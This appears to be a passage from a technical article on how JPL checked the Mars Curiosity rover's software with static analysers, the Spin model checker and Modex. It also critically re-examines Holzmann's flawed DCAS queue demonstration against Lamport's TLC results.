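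Three of the four analysers survive in some form. Expert Insights' *Best 8 Static Code Analysis Solutions For Development Teams (2026)* lists Coverity as a product of Black Duck. CodeSonar now belongs to CodeSecure, which still advertises its work on Curiosity in *NASA: Mars Curiosity Rover*. GitHub bought Semmle in 2019 and turned its technology into CodeQL. Scrub's developers dropped support for Semmle in version 2.4, according to the release notes on Safety CLI. The current version supports CodeQL but not Uno.

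Some tools also still check code against JPL's rules. Verifysoft, which distributes CodeSonar, says on its *CodeSonar* page that the tool can check both the *Power of Ten* and the longer JPL standard. According to NASA's *Usage* guide, the public version of Scrub offers *Power of Ten* checks with CodeSonar and CodeQL but not with Coverity.

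## Checking multithreaded code with the Spin model checker

Coding rules and static analysers can remove some causes of race conditions, but they do not test the different orders in which tasks might run. Holzmann called model checking JPL's strongest check for multithreaded code, and the team used it on several critical parts of MSL.

### Why tests miss race conditions

For *n* tasks of *k* steps each, the number of possible orders can reach (*nk*)!/(*k*!)ⁿ, according to Musuvathi and Qadeer in *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*. With ten steps per task, going from two tasks to three raises the number from 184,756 to about 5.6 trillion. Testing them all at a million per second would take about two months, and real tasks have far more than ten steps. Musuvathi and Qadeer wrote that even after days of testing, the fraction of orders covered is unknown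 and probably very low.

The *Modex 2.8 User Guide* points out that testers usually can't see exactly how the tasks interleaved. They also can't force the tasks to repeat a particular order, so an engineer who sees a failure once may be unable to reproduce it.

Multithreaded code can fail even when its tasks run in a simple order. Musuvathi and Qadeer found nine previously unknown bugs in real multithreaded programs, and each appeared in a run that interrupted a working task no more than twice, at the wrong moments.

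### How Spin searches a model

Holzmann began developing Spin in the early 1980s, and it has been free since 1989. By 1997, when his overview *The Model Checker SPIN* appeared, it had exposed design errors in distributed algorithms and in code for telephone exchanges. Engineers later used it on software for several spacecraft. *Formal Specification and Quantitative Analysis of a Constellation of Navigation Satellites* (2014) reports that Spin found five previously unknown errors, one of them a major design flaw, in a control program for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe.

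Spin normally works on a model of a program, and the model is written in a language called Promela. According to Dr. Dobb's *Reliable design of concurrent software*, the model must have a finite number of states and leave no part of the system's behaviour undefined. If the program reacts to radio commands, for example, the model must include a source of commands. A state records how far each task has got and the value of every variable.

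A basic search works like this:

1. Spin starts from the initial state, chooses a task that can run and executes its next step.
2. It checks the new state against the requirements and stores it.
3. It continues until no task can run or it reaches a state that it has already stored. It then goes back to the last state with an untried choice and takes that one.
4. It stops when no choices remain or when it finds a violation. In the second case, it produces an error trace, which lists the steps that led to the failure.

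Storing the states it has visited saves Spin much repeated work. If two tasks of ten steps share no data, each can be at only 11 points in its work, so the 184,756 possible orders of their steps pass through only 121 states. Shared data increases the number of states because different orders can then leave different values in memory.

The simplest requirements are assertions and the absence of deadlock, in which tasks wait for each other forever. Engineers can also write requirements in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. For instance, they could require that every task that requests a lock eventually gets it, a condition that Spirit's software violated.

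### From C code to a model

One of the two ways JPL built its models for MSL was with Modex, a tool that extracts a Spin model directly from C code. JPL used it for critical multithreaded algorithms. Holzmann had described an earlier extractor, AX, in *Logic Verification of ANSI-C code with SPIN*. The first major use of model extraction was on a Bell Labs telephone switch between 1998 and 2001, where it found bugs significantly more effectively than standard testing, according to Holzmann and Ruys (2005).

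To use Modex, an engineer writes a short configuration file that names the functions to extract and the tasks that will call them. By default, Modex turns each C statement into one step of the model and keeps the program's control flow. The engineer can add rules that leave out irrelevant details and replace hardware with a small program that imitates its responses.

The *Modex 2.8 User Guide* gives an example in which two tasks each add one to a shared number that starts at zero. The second task then asserts that the number is one. A test can pass every time if the second task always finishes before the first has updated the number. Modex and Spin find an eight-step run in which the number is two.

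For larger subsystems, JPL's engineers wrote the models by hand. The largest model covered a data-management module of about 45,000 lines of C. The engineers worked closely with the module's designer to reduce its design to a model of about 1,600 lines.

JPL also checked the algorithm that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control when they start up. Holzmann wrote that in most cases model checking found subtle concurrency flaws, and that JPL removed several vulnerabilities before launch. He does not say how many there were, how serious they were or which components contained them.

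### Checking the flash file system

JPL used Spin differently on MSL's flash file system, the successor to the kind that had failed on Spirit. Spin ran the real C code instead of a model of it, as Groce and colleagues explain. Engineers wrote a small Promela program that chose file operations, such as creating or deleting a file, and sometimes simulated a reboot or a hardware fault. Spin applied the same operations to the flash file system and to a second one that kept its files in working memory, and the program compared the results. If the results differed, at least one of the file systems was wrong. JPL also ran comparisons with an independently developed file system in case the first two contained the same mistake.

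These runs tested sequences of operations, not interleavings of tasks. JPL came to repeat them routinely after every change to the code, and Holzmann wrote that the team was often surprised by how easily the tests caught new errors.

JPL first tested its file systems with randomly chosen operations. Random testing and model checking together made up most of the automated testing, which found hundreds of errors across several file systems. When Groce and colleagues compared the two methods, random testing did better at first, but model checking overtook it in less than an hour. After three hours, random testing had covered no more than 65% of the known reachable states in a simplified description of the flash memory, while Spin had covered all of them.

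Spin could not search every state of the full system. Even with a very small flash memory, the file system had trillions of reachable states, and week-long runs on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory did not finish. The engineers therefore had Spin treat some different states as the same. If two such states later behave differently, Spin may follow only one and miss an error that the other leads to. Groce and colleagues accepted this risk because they were using Spin to find bugs, not to prove that none remained.

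Spin missed some errors. To keep the search manageable, the engineers had allowed only reasonable values for file sizes and similar inputs. In a low-level storage module, extremely large values could overflow in a safety check and make the program go past the end of a buffer. Neither Spin nor random testing found this error, but JPL found it with a tool that calculates which inputs would send a program down a new path.

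Over four months, after the test program had seemed mature, JPL also found several faults in it that had made it miss basic errors in the file system. The team became suspicious only because the developers had found such errors in other tests.

A full mathematical proof would have given stronger assurance, but JPL could not complete one. After about three months and more than 230 theorems, Groce's colleagues had proved only part of what they needed to show about one function, which creates directories, and their proofs covered only the function's design.

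### The queue example and its flawed test

To show how Modex and Spin work together, Holzmann used an algorithm for a two-ended queue, a list where tasks can add or remove values at either end. David Detlefs and colleagues had published the algorithm in 2000 with a summary of a proof that it was correct.

The algorithm avoids locks by using an instruction called DCAS (double compare-and-swap), which compares two words of memory with their expected values. If both match, DCAS replaces both in a single step that no other task can interrupt. Otherwise, it changes nothing and the calling task tries again. When a task adds a value to an empty queue, for example, it must change the pointers to the left and right ends together.

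Simon Doherty later tried to formalise the proof with a theorem prover and found that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. Each proof attempt, including a successful one for a corrected version of the algorithm, reportedly took several months. In *DCAS is not a silver bullet for nonblocking algorithm design* (2004), Doherty, Detlefs and colleagues concluded that DCAS does not make even ordinary data structures of this kind easy to design or verify. Five of the algorithm's six original designers co-wrote the paper.

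Holzmann wanted to show that Modex and Spin could find the flaw in minutes. His test driver, the code that exercises the queue, had two tasks. A writer added the numbers 0 to 9 at the right end, and a reader removed numbers from the same end. An assertion checked that the reader received 0 first, then 1, and so on. If the queue was empty, the reader tried again.

After Holzmann wrote a nine-line configuration file, a single command, `modex -run dcas.c`, ran the rest of the check in about 12 seconds. The search itself took 0.02 seconds, and Modex, Spin and the C compiler took the remaining time to prepare it. Spin reported that the assertion could fail. In the error trace, the writer began to add 0 but paused just before the DCAS that would have attached it to the queue. The reader still received 0, and then received 0 again when the assertion required 1.

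Thorkil Naur, a reader, pointed out in a letter to the magazine that the driver was wrong. Values added and removed at the same end come back in reverse order. If the writer adds 0 and then 1 before the reader starts, a correct queue returns 1 first, and the assertion fails. He also noted that the printed failure was much simpler than the one Doherty had found, which suggested that Spin had detected a mistake in the driver, not the algorithm. Holzmann agreed that the driver was flawed and offered readers a corrected version on request.

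Reverse order does not explain the printed trace, however, because Naur's example needs two completed additions and the trace contains none. The trace also seems inconsistent. The writer checks a pointer at the right end of the queue and finds the queue empty. The reader then checks the same pointer and finds the queue not empty, although no step in between changes the pointer. Holzmann did not print the code that sets up the queue, so it is unclear whether the problem lay there, in the extracted model or in the trace.

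### The algorithm's real defects

The algorithm has two defects, and a model checker can find both. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, described how in *Checking a Multithreaded Algorithm with +CAL* (2006). He knew that someone had reported a bug, but not what it was. He rewrote the algorithm by hand in his own modelling language and checked it with the model checker TLC.

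The first defect is that a task can get the answer "empty" when the queue is not empty. TLC found this in about 20 seconds with two processes (tasks, in this case). One process adds a value at each end and starts to remove one, while the other tries to remove a value from the left and wrongly gets that answer. Lamport estimated that he had spent less than ten hours on the effort up to that point.

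Lamport then read Doherty's account and learned of the second defect, in which two processes remove the same value. TLC found it with three processes. Lamport first used a simplified model that combined some steps, and a series of runs on it took a few hours. On the most detailed model, the search took a little more than a month. After he removed two unnecessary steps and moved to a computer with more memory, it took 40 hours and examined 157 million states.

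In his reply to Naur, Holzmann wrote that exposing "the bug" takes at least three processes. That fits the double removal, but Lamport needed only two processes to produce the false "empty". Holzmann's original driver could not have revealed a false "empty", because its reader retried after an "empty" result. Both of Lamport's failing runs also used both ends of the queue, while the driver used only the right end.

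The printed example therefore does not show that Modex and Spin can find the algorithm's known defects in 12 seconds. Holzmann replied that the corrected version exposes the bug, but he did not say how long this took. According to Lamport, Doherty had also reproduced the bug with Spin, but with a model he wrote for that purpose after discovering the bug. The flaws that JPL reported finding in MSL's own code came from separate checks, so none of this casts doubt on them.

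### What a clean run establishes

If a model checker completes its search without finding an error, the model meets the stated requirement within the chosen limits, but it may still break a requirement that nobody wrote down. Before Lamport found the false "empty", TLC had searched a version with two processes and three memory locations for 17 minutes and reported no errors. That version was large enough to contain the defect, but TLC was not checking for wrong "empty" answers because Lamport had removed a faulty test for them and not yet replaced it.

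A search with two processes would not have revealed a double removal that needs three. Engineers cannot simply add more processes, because the number of states grows exponentially. Lamport believed that almost every error shows up in a very small version of an algorithm, but that even this version may be too large to check. In his experience, model checking was also unlikely to catch subtle errors in fault-tolerant algorithms that rely on replication and unbounded counters.

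Spin's result applies to the real program only if the model matches it, as *A Spin-based model checking for the simple concurrent program* (2018) stresses. When Spin reports an error, engineers can use the trace to check whether the real code would fail in the same way, but a run that finds no errors gives them no trace to check.

Automatic extraction reduces this risk but does not remove it. By default, Modex assumes that two tasks never call the same function at once, according to the *Modex 2.8 User Guide*. If they do, the search won't cover the ways those calls could interfere. In 2023, a programmer reported on NetBSD's tech-kern mailing list that an extracted model and a hand-written model of the same code seemed to leave out slightly different paths. The programmer had not yet worked out why.

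A person who writes a model by hand can also misread the code or leave out a detail that matters. After finishing his checks, Lamport noticed that he had mistakenly let one step of his model use two shared variables, which the original algorithm did not allow. Correcting this did not change the outcome, but a similar mistake could hide the one interruption that causes a failure. JPL's model of the data-management module left out far more, and it could become outdated whenever a programmer changed the code. Holzmann does not say how JPL checked that the 1,600-line model still matched the module's 45,000 lines of code.
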